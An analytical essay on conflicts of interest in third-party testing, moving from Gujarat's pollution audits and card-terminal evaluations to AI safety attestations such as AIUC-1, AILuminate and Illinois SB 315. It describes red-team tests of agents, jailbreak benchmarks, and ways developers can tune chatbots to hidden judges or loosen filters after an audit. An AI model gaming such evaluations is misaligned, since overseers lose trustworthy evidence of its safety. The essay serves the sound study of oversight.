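Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and send the results to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

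A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants said they paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and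 the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. An invented reading in that range passes without looking too good to be true. Auditors seem to have reported such readings even for some very clean plants, perhaps because measuring a low reading properly would have cost more.

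Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the difference between the systems did not come only from the new one attracting more honest auditors.

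The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants strongly affect the average. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

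The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. That fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. An honest audit changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on it.

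### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone. They have some weaker evidence about two of the changes.

Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling until then, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. The bonuses are the obvious explanation, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence that back-checks improve accuracy is more tentative. Auditors reported more accurately on plants under the old system when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients in that system, perhaps because they realised that their other reports might be checked too.

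No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, the two changes that directly addressed the plant's power over its auditor. The trial therefore doesn't show that removing that power would be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be, because an assigned auditor whom nobody checks could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or accept a side payment. They also doubt that back-checks alone would do much, since auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. These arguments are plausible but theoretical, and the trial offers little guidance to a regulator that can afford only one of the four changes and must decide which to pick.

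Gujarat kept random assignment. According to J-PAL, the regulator issued new rules in 2015, and software now assigns auditors across the state so that neither plants nor officials can choose them. The plants still pay, but the fee is fixed. If a plant can't choose its auditor or vary the fee, its money probably buys very little influence, so who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. The trial did not test random assignment with plants paying a fixed fee.

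### Card terminals that passed

A second team can check a pollution test by measuring the pollution itself. A security evaluation is harder to check, because a laboratory that reports no weakness may have been lenient, may have missed one by bad luck, or may be right. Sometimes an outsider breaks the product and shows that the laboratory missed a weakness.

Britain's "Chip and PIN" cards carried a magnetic strip as well as a chip. Anyone who captured a card's details and PIN could make a strip-only copy and use it in cash machines that did not read chips, mostly abroad. The shop's card terminal handled both the details and the PIN, so it had to protect them even from dishonest staff. Under Visa's rules, a terminal met this requirement if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or if a PIN-stealing bug would be detectable, take more than ten hours to insert,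 or cost more than $25,000.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson tested two approved terminals that were among the most widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought them online for less than $20 each. With some practice, they could tap a terminal in minutes using a bent paper clip, a needle and a short length of wire. The recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to their public summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. They repeated the attack for the BBC in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN.

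Sensors and hard resin protected the terminals' cryptographic keys fairly well, and those keys mattered most to the banks. But the customer's card details and PIN travelled unencrypted along a line that these defences didn't cover.

### "Evaluated" and "certified"

Vendors could advertise the Ingenico terminal as having passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. The vendor writes a "security target", which sets out what the product protects and against what threats, often basing it on a "protection profile", a set of requirements for that type of product. The vendor then hires a licensed commercial laboratory to evaluate the product against the target. A national body, which in Britain was then GCHQ, reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

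Murdoch, Bond and Anderson point out in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that a national body reviews the laboratory's evaluation partly because the laboratory has a conflict of interest. The body can reject a poor report and take away the laboratory's licence. No national body reviewed the evaluation of the Ingenico terminal. Instead, APACS, the banks' trade association, approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. APACS was careful to call such terminals "evaluated", but some vendors called them "certified". GCHQ told the researchers that it objected only to the word "certified".

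In November 2007, three months before they published their paper, the researchers had sent a draft to everyone involved. Ingenico and Visa never answered their questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione design, referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods, and it left the terminals in use. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation scheme that published its reports, while GCHQ told the researchers that the Common Criteria required publication.

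APACS called the number of compromised terminals in Britain "minimal", but the researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused people of stealing eight-figure sums.

This case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial about the effect of letting vendors choose their laboratory, because other things went wrong too. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements, which were based on the assumption that hardware could protect the connection between card and terminal. No single evaluator was responsible for checking how the choices of card issuers, terminal makers and payment networks fitted together. The specifications and test documents ran to more than 3,600 pages, and some decisions that affected security appeared only in banks' confidential papers.

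However, the weakness was already known. A survey carried out mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's own engineers, had described this class of attack. A laboratory that faces an impossible requirement can also always report that the product fails, although this is the result it has most reason to avoid when the vendor is paying.

Murdoch and colleagues trace the arrangement back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, which recommended that experts test a computer system on behalf of whoever was responsible for running it. At first the National Security Agency did the testing. Under later schemes, vendors hired commercial laboratories to do it. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business.

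Bank customers had the most to lose from a bad evaluation but had no part in it. When they disputed withdrawals, banks cited their systems' certification as evidence that the customer was careless or lying, often without disclosing the evaluation reports. A bank that can pass the loss to the customer has less reason to insist on a demanding laboratory.

Drimer and colleagues proposed rewarding outsiders who find flaws in evaluated products. The reward would be $10,000 per flaw at the third of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels and $100,000 at the fourth. The certification bodies would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its regulator money. The researchers had reason to think outsiders needed encouragement, because theirs was the first open evaluation of any of the more than 200 types of terminal that vendors had offered in Europe.

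### Scoring an attack by the effort it takes

Like the injection testers described earlier, Common Criteria evaluators don't have to stop at a fixed list of attacks, and they rate each attack by its attack potential. Version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation manual gives points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. An evaluator might have scored the attack on the card terminals like this:

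| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month to develop | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient, but not expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Publicly available | 0 |
| Access | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

The easiest attack determines the product's rating. If that attack scores at least 10 points, the product resists attackers with "basic" potential. The next level requires 14, "moderate" requires 20 and "high" requires 25. If the easiest attack on the terminal scored 12, the terminal would resist only attackers with basic potential.

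Visa's limits of ten hours and $25,000 were a cruder version of the same idea. Like injection tests, such a scale should go out of date more slowly than a list of fakes, but it leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator counted a couple of hundred pounds' worth of electronics as standard equipment, the total would fall to 8 and the terminal would fail even the basic level. If the evaluator decided that the attack needed an expert, the total would rise to 15 and the terminal would move up a level. Drimer and colleagues list overestimating the cost of an attack among the ways an evaluation can fail. A laboratory could please its client this way without inventing any data, and that would be harder to prove than the misreporting the colleges proved against Gujarat's auditors.

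### Flaws that careful evaluators miss

A tester with no conflict of interest can still miss a flaw. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard their cryptographic keys, was certified at the highest level of FIPS-140, an American security standard. Its layers of mesh, resin and sensors were very hard to get through. But Murdoch and colleagues explain that the evaluation covered only the hardware and core software, not the banking software that decided who could do what with the keys.

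That software allowed both 56-bit keys, which were short enough to guess by trying every possibility, and much stronger 112-bit keys made of two 56-bit halves. It sensibly refused to release a strong key under the protection of a weak one. It did not, however, stop a user from joining two weak keys to make a strong one. An attacker could guess each weak key separately, join them, and have the device release its other keys under the result. Guessing a true 112-bit key takes up to 2<sup>112</sup> tries, but guessing two 56-bit keys one after the other takes at most

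$$2^{56} + 2^{56} = 2^{57}$$

In 2001 the guessing took two days. An evaluator working for the banks might have insisted on including the software in the test, so the choice of tester may have affected the test's scope, though not its honesty.

The ROCA flaw is harder to blame on scope. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University found it in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. Common Criteria-certified chips used the library to generate RSA keys, which depend on large secret prime numbers. To save time, the library chose primes that followed a pattern, which left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. For common key lengths, a determined criminal could afford to work out the private key from the public key alone. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

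Infineon had kept the library's code secret, and the researchers found the pattern by studying keys the chips had produced. Evaluators at the higher Common Criteria levels see design documents that outsiders don't, so neither lack of expertise nor lack of access convincingly excuses their missing the pattern. A laboratory chosen by the government might well have missed it too.

### Who applies for a certificate

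A certificate can also mislead buyers because of which companies apply for it. TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they followed its privacy rules. A famous site gains little from such a seal, whereas a dubious one may gain a lot of customers. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, dubious sites will end up with more than their share of the seals, a problem economists call adverse selection.

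Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives a simple test from Bayes' rule. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it has the seal. Seeing the seal should make a visitor more confident only if

$$P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \text{not } t)$$

In other words, trustworthy sites have to be more likely than untrustworthy ones to carry the seal. To find out which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software signed up with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

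Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The odds of being untrustworthy were therefore higher with the seal by a factor of

$$\frac{0.054/0.946}{0.025/0.975} \approx 2.2$$

Because few sites had the seal, an untrustworthy site was also roughly 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

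TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said it turned down an average of 12% of applicants and required changes from every site before certifying it. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had criticised four certified sites by name, and TRUSTe said two of them had left the programme and a third had appeared on its customer list by mistake.

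The privacy objection is partly fair, since a site can send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking its privacy policy, as Edelman accepts. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. The 12% rejection rate is less persuasive, because a certifier can reject that share of applicants and still certify a worse group than average if enough of its applicants are bad.

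Edelman counted 3,416 complaints on TRUSTe's own website since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a site to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared it.

BBBOnLine, which offered a rival seal, also depended on fees from the sites it certified. Its requirements were somewhat stricter, and Edelman found that its seal was a weak positive sign. So a certifier paid by its clients can still give buyers useful information if it rejects enough applicants.

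### Arguments for letting the tested party choose

The evidence above suggests that accreditation doesn't reliably keep vendor-selected testers honest. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who misreported, and a government body had licensed the laboratory that passed the Ingenico terminal. Accreditation mostly checks whether a tester has the staff and equipment to do the job. The back-checks in Gujarat probably worked better because they checked whether the auditors had actually done it. An accreditor could repeat a sample of tests too, but it would have to be willing to withdraw a licence.

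Reputation is a better argument, and the Gujarat market offers some support for it. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that worked under the old system. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, but accuracy varied widely, and the best firms showed no bias. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with about 12% higher pay per audit and a 22% lower chance that the regulator would take costly action against the client. With only 17 firms, the difference in pay could easily be due to chance.

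Duflo and colleagues favour the explanation that clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they were clean. The regulator's head said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Reputation therefore kept some honest auditors in business, but it didn't make the others honest, since dirty plants didn't want an accurate report. Reputation also can't help a reader who doesn't know who did the test. APACS kept its laboratory's name secret, so no merchant could have chosen a terminal because a stricter laboratory had tested it.

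Legal liability could give a tester something to lose besides a client. To sue, an injured person has to know who did the test and what the report said, and British cardholders could find out neither. The person would also have to show that the laboratory was negligent, which is difficult when competent evaluators miss flaws like ROCA. But if liability were too strict, good laboratories might refuse to test risky products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for AI company auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as the protection does not leave a gap in liability.

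Someone other than the tested company could pay for the testing. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and levies on the whole industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, and IIHS shows that insurer-funded testing can work. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, so it might give little attention to harms outside its policies. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model because they think there is too little evidence to choose.

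The hardest argument to answer is that a tester the company trusts may see far more than a hostile one, and might find more flaws despite its conflict of interest. IIHS can buy a car, and the Cambridge researchers could buy a terminal, but nobody can buy an AI company's training records or interview its staff without its consent. Even the Cambridge researchers needed help from merchants, who feared that their banks would punish them for it.

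But the same dependence gives the company power over the tester. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who need access to an AI developer's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. Assessors can feel this pressure even if the developer doesn't pay them, so changing who pays would not remove it.

In Gujarat, plants had to admit auditors they had not chosen, because the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit or cut off its water and electricity. Auditors who need time to learn a complicated business could keep the same client for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits, without the client being able to choose or dismiss them. Even with these penalties, about three in ten plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, and others took the risk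 of being penalised.

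## AI safety attestations on sale, in law and proposed

Illinois, like Gujarat, has made audits mandatory for some companies. From 2028, the largest AI developers will need an audit every year, but each will choose its own auditor. Companies can already buy other attestations for their AI systems, and some schemes are still only proposals.

Some of these schemes test how a model behaves by sending it requests and recording what it does. Others check whether a company follows its own framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and limit serious risks. For example, a company might commit in its framework to test each new model's ability to help with cyberattacks and to have a named executive approve the release. An auditor can confirm that the company did both without finding out how much the model helps attackers. A tester can find that out for one version of the model, but the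 test doesn't show whether the company will test the next one.

The table compares six schemes. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which not only answer questions but also take actions such as issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, runs it. AILuminate is a set of grades for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. SB 315 is the Illinois law. The EU's code of practice offers developers of general-purpose models a way to comply with its AI Act. The AI Assurance Levels are a proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

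| Scheme | What it attests | Who picks the tester | What the tester may see | How long it lasts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and tested behaviour | Vendor picks the auditor; AIUC runs the tests | Policies, records and the working agent | 12 months, with tests every quarter | Certificate and badge |
| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers to hidden prompts | MLCommons runs the test itself | The answers | Tied to one version of the test | Overall grade and one per hazard |
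| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | The company | Documents, staff and daily practice | Three years, with yearly checks | Normally just the certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer's compliance with its own framework | The developer | What the act obliges the developer to open | One year | Redacted results |
| EU code of practice | A model's most serious risks | The developer | The model, with access suited to the evaluation | Until the developer must update its risk report | A summary, where needed |
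| AI Assurance Levels | From one system up to the whole company | Open, with rules against shopping around | From an interface up to everything | From weeks to continuous | Summary or redacted report |

Only AILuminate relies entirely on a fixed test suite. AIUC-1 fixes the categories of its tests and how often they are run, but not every attack. ISO/IEC 42001 and SB 315 contain no test suite. Under the EU code and the AI Assurance Levels, evaluators can use ready-made tests but must adapt them to the model. The history of liveness and antivirus testing is therefore relevant mainly to AILuminate and AIUC-1. The evidence from Gujarat on auditors chosen by their clients applies to most of the entries in the table.

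### What AIUC-1 tests

Accredited outside auditors currently assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and then issues the certificate. AIUC gives this account in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, holds the certificate. Its writer Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory.

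Many of the requirements concern paperwork, such as a plan for who does what after a security breach. Others call for outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent gives harmful answers, strays from its intended topics, makes things up or uses its tools without authorization. For example, a tester might try to get an agent that handles payments to issue a refund nobody approved.

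AIUC-1 sets one of its lightest requirements for the gravest harms. Vendors must "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, but the standard has no outside test devoted to it. This may be reasonable for a customer-service agent, since most of that risk comes from the underlying model, which another company usually makes. But a buyer who sees "society" among the certificate's six areas could easily assume that somebody had tested for catastrophic misuse.

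ElevenLabs advertises 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. If the agents had passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate in that category below about 0.7%. Limebear gives the number of tests but not the number of failures. The audit report contains pass and failure rates, so a customer can ask for them.

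AIUC-1 accounts for the passage of time better than most of the schemes described so far. The certificate lapses after a year, and AIUC may update the standard every quarter to cover new kinds of attack. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too.

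He also warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data it has. An agent can change completely when its owner gives it a new tool or lets it spend more money. AIUC seems to recognize this, since it advised the Financial Stability Board that a good assurance record would list the exact configuration assessed, the test dates, any unresolved findings and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. If every AIUC-1 certificate came with a public record like this, buyers would learn far more than they can from a badge.

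Reusing earlier work makes the question of configuration more important. Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. Auditing the platform's encryption again for every customer would add little. But each customer's instructions, data and permissions are new, and AIUC itself argues that a provider's certificate cannot show whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. The value of the customer's certificate therefore depends on how rigorously AIUC tests those new parts.

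### AIUC's conflict of interest and the insurance argument

As with liveness tests, the vendor picks and pays the auditor that judges its product. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and others, including BSI, now offer the same audit, so vendors can shop around. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas outside accreditation bodies oversee the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

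AIUC's own position is more unusual. According to Zeltser, it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser doesn't mention that AIUC also helps clients find and close gaps in their safeguards before it runs the tests, as Sigman (2026) explains for Schellman in *What is AIUC-1?*. This probably makes agents safer, but it also means that AIUC tests work it has helped to do, and a failure would reflect badly on its own advice.

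AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is good in principle and resembles the one for insurer-funded crash tests. Its strength in practice depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears, since companies that sell insurance often pass part of the risk to others.

In an invented case, a partner insurer carries most of the risk and AIUC earns a commission on each policy. The owner of a doubtful agent pays a premium of $100,000, and the expected claims are $150,000. If AIUC receives a 20% commission and bears 10% of the claims, it earns $20,000 and expects to lose $15,000, for an expected gain of $5,000 on a policy that loses money overall. Its partner would eventually notice and might end the arrangement, so AIUC still has an incentive to be careful, but that incentive works slowly because claims may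 take years to arrive. A buyer relying on the founders' argument should therefore ask what share of the losses AIUC carries.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns, against its own market interest, that many companies relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests had a blind spot, it would apply to every agent AIUC certified.

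### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate has a much simpler design. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0, which covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons bought prompts from three suppliers and made two sets of 12,000, with 1,000 for each hazard. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret for official tests. It also holds more prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them in and look for signs that a developer has tuned its system to the old ones. MLCommons uses a group of AI models to judge whether each answer violates the written standard.

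Keeping the official prompts secret stops a developer from teaching its chatbot the right answers to them, but the developer can still prepare for prompts of the same type, because MLCommons drew the official and practice prompts at random from one pool. MLCommons also keeps secret how it combines the judges' verdicts, fearing that someone would use the method to get a perfect score. But according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, an online practice test uses the same private judging system as the official one, so a developer can learn by trial and error what the judges object to. This resembles a liveness vendor training on its own paper masks and has the same mixed benefits.

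The prompts imitate users who ask for harmful material outright and users who give a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. MLCommons left out experts who keep adjusting their attacks, and *AILuminate* warns that they would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

The grade depends on the share of answers that the judges mark as violating the standard. For "Excellent", a chatbot needs 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 answers in 12,000. The other four grades depend on a comparison with a reference system:

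$$S^* = \frac{\text{violating share of the tested chatbot}}{\text{violating share of the reference system}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". If the reference system gave 120 violating answers, a chatbot could give up to 179 and still be "Good".

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Models this small can run on modest hardware. A "Good" grade for a leading company's chatbot therefore means it is about as safe, on these prompts, as a good small model. The standard should rise as small models improve, without a committee having to agree on a new pass mark. But a buyer can't tell from a "Good" grade how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

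### Errors in the grades

The judges cause most of the uncertainty. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful answers as possible, and as a result they often condemn harmless ones. It argues that this largely cancels out, since the judges treat the reference system in the same way. It cancels out only in part. Suppose a chatbot really gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the reference system 1% of the time, so that the true ratio is 0.2. If the judges catch all of those and also wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers, the measured ratio is

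$$\frac{0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.02}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.74$$

The chatbot is five times safer than the reference but gets a "Good" instead of a "Very Good". The same error would make a bad chatbot look safer than it is by pulling its ratio down towards 1. The 2% is illustrative, but any sizeable rate of false alarms pushes grades towards the middle.

Comparison with the reference system can't help with the "Excellent" grade. With that error rate, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would score 2%, twenty times the limit of 0.1%. No system had received an "Excellent" for safety when MLCommons released its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test whose prompts contain tricks meant to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The judges' errors may be as much the reason as the chatbots' answers.

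The grades for single hazards rest on only 1,000 prompts each, so luck matters more. Leave the judges' errors aside, and take a chatbot that answers 0.3% of self-harm prompts badly, three times the limit for "Excellent". It gets the top grade for that hazard if it fails on one prompt or none, which happens with probability

$$0.997^{1000} + 1000 \times 0.003 \times 0.997^{999} \approx 0.20$$

The score counts only violating answers, so a useless chatbot that refused every request would earn an "Excellent". The grade has no equivalent of the rate at which a detector rejects genuine users, a measure familiar from liveness letters. One hazard is also easy to prepare for, because a chatbot may give medical, legal, financial or election advice as long as it adds a disclaimer, and the judges don't consider whether the advice is right.

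MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, for both English and French, which makes AILuminate much more informative than a bare pass. Developers must state the version and language of the official test, and they may not publicise their practice results. This ban prevents a company from advertising the best of its practice runs, but it also means that outsiders don't learn how many practice runs came before the official one.

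The draft jailbreak test is less open. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems, as the US government did with liveness vendors. It also said that the judges' error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

MLCommons (2026) has since announced an assurance programme backed by a coalition that includes KPMG, Google and Microsoft. Developers could buy practice and official testing as a service, and a "risk label" would summarise the results for non-specialists. Google and Microsoft make chatbots of the kind that AILuminate grades, so the programme depends partly on the support of companies it will test. A label would make the grades easier to use, but it would also put readers one step further from the error bands, which for some systems already span more than one grade.

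MLCommons likens its work to government crash ratings for new cars, which helped raise the market share of five-star models to over 86% in one large market. That rise shows that manufacturers responded to the ratings. The evidence that crash tests saved lives comes from separate research on deaths, and the case for AILuminate would need similar evidence from people who use chatbots.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

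A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone having tested its models. The standard covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. As MLCommons observes, it doesn't specify the measurements a company would need to show that a model's risks are acceptable. (MLCommons sells such measurements, but the observation is correct.)

The certification body first spends a day or two on the documents and on meetings with the people responsible. It usually returns four to twelve weeks later to examine whether the management system works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Yearly surveillance audits follow, and Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* places full re-certification in the third year. AI can change a lot in three years, although procedures change more slowly than models do.

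IBM's ISO 42001 certificate covers the management system behind its Granite language models, as *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) correctly states. Someone who hears only that "Granite has ISO certification" will probably think that Granite itself was tested. The certificate does give IBM's customers a reason to believe that somebody is responsible for assessing the models' risks and that an auditor has seen that work being done. A vendor can't really tune a model to such an audit, but it can produce good documents and follow them just well enough to pass.

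### Audits under Illinois law

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

The act takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Each large developer must publish a framework and update it every year. The framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and the dangers of models the developer uses only internally. The auditor examines whether the developer has followed its framework.

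An obvious objection is that developers write the document against which the auditor judges them, so a company with an ambitious framework can fail while one that promised little passes. Vendors of Common Criteria products are in a similar position because they write their own security targets. Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules for every developer, and that critics can compare the public frameworks and shame the weak ones. I think that answer is fairly strong when the promises are clear.

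It is weaker for vague promises, because an auditor can hardly find that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures. The prospect of an audit also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

The developer hires the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out the crudest pressure, where an auditor is paid only for a favourable report. The auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, and with few large developers to audit, losing one as a client would hurt its business. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to worry about that, although the Illinois regulator could at any time have a second team repeat part of an audit.

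Readers will get a redacted version of the results. If the redactions cover only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, readers will still learn far more than they would from an iBeta letter. The act also exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law, so journalists can't count on getting the rest. Only the state can enforce the act, through civil penalties. Injured people can't sue under it, so developers have less to fear from a careless audit than they might under a liability rule.

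### The EU code, Connecticut and licensed verifiers

The EU's code of practice comes closer to testing behaviour. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models for severe risks, as well as evaluating them itself. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A developer could benefit from a half-hearted search under the second exception, so the code calls for an early effort, such as a public call for applicants. The developer chooses the evaluator, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself under the AI Act, so the developer has less to gain from picking a lenient one.

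Connecticut has chosen a voluntary pilot. A voluntary scheme is a cheap way to find out what works, and no company has to close because it can't find an auditor. But the developers who most need checking can decline to take part, as many weak performers did with MITRE's evaluations. Even a careful pilot may therefore show little about how the checks would work on a reluctant company.

A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would create licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers or their models against safety requirements. If Congress does not pass such a bill before its newly elected members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

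The argument for private verifiers, which Brundage and colleagues also make, is that governments lack the staff and speed to test AI systems on their own. The main objection is that IVOs might compete for developers' business by being lenient, and that the government might never revoke a licence, as seems to have happened with the laboratories that test payment terminals and similar products. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

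Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 proposals differ on who should choose the evaluator. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick people who understand its systems, trust them with its secrets and bring them in well before a release. An evaluator chosen by somebody else has less reason to please the developer, but may need longer to learn the system. An evaluator who works for several rivals could also carry information between them. Gujarat's solution, assigning auditors at random from an approved list, would deal with the incentive to please the developer but not with the other two problems. The list might also be very short for some risks, such as biological weapons, because only a handful of evaluators are competent to assess them.

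### What four levels of audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. An auditor may check a company's best-known chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Their AI Assurance Levels are meant to let readers see which of these errors an auditor has ruled out.

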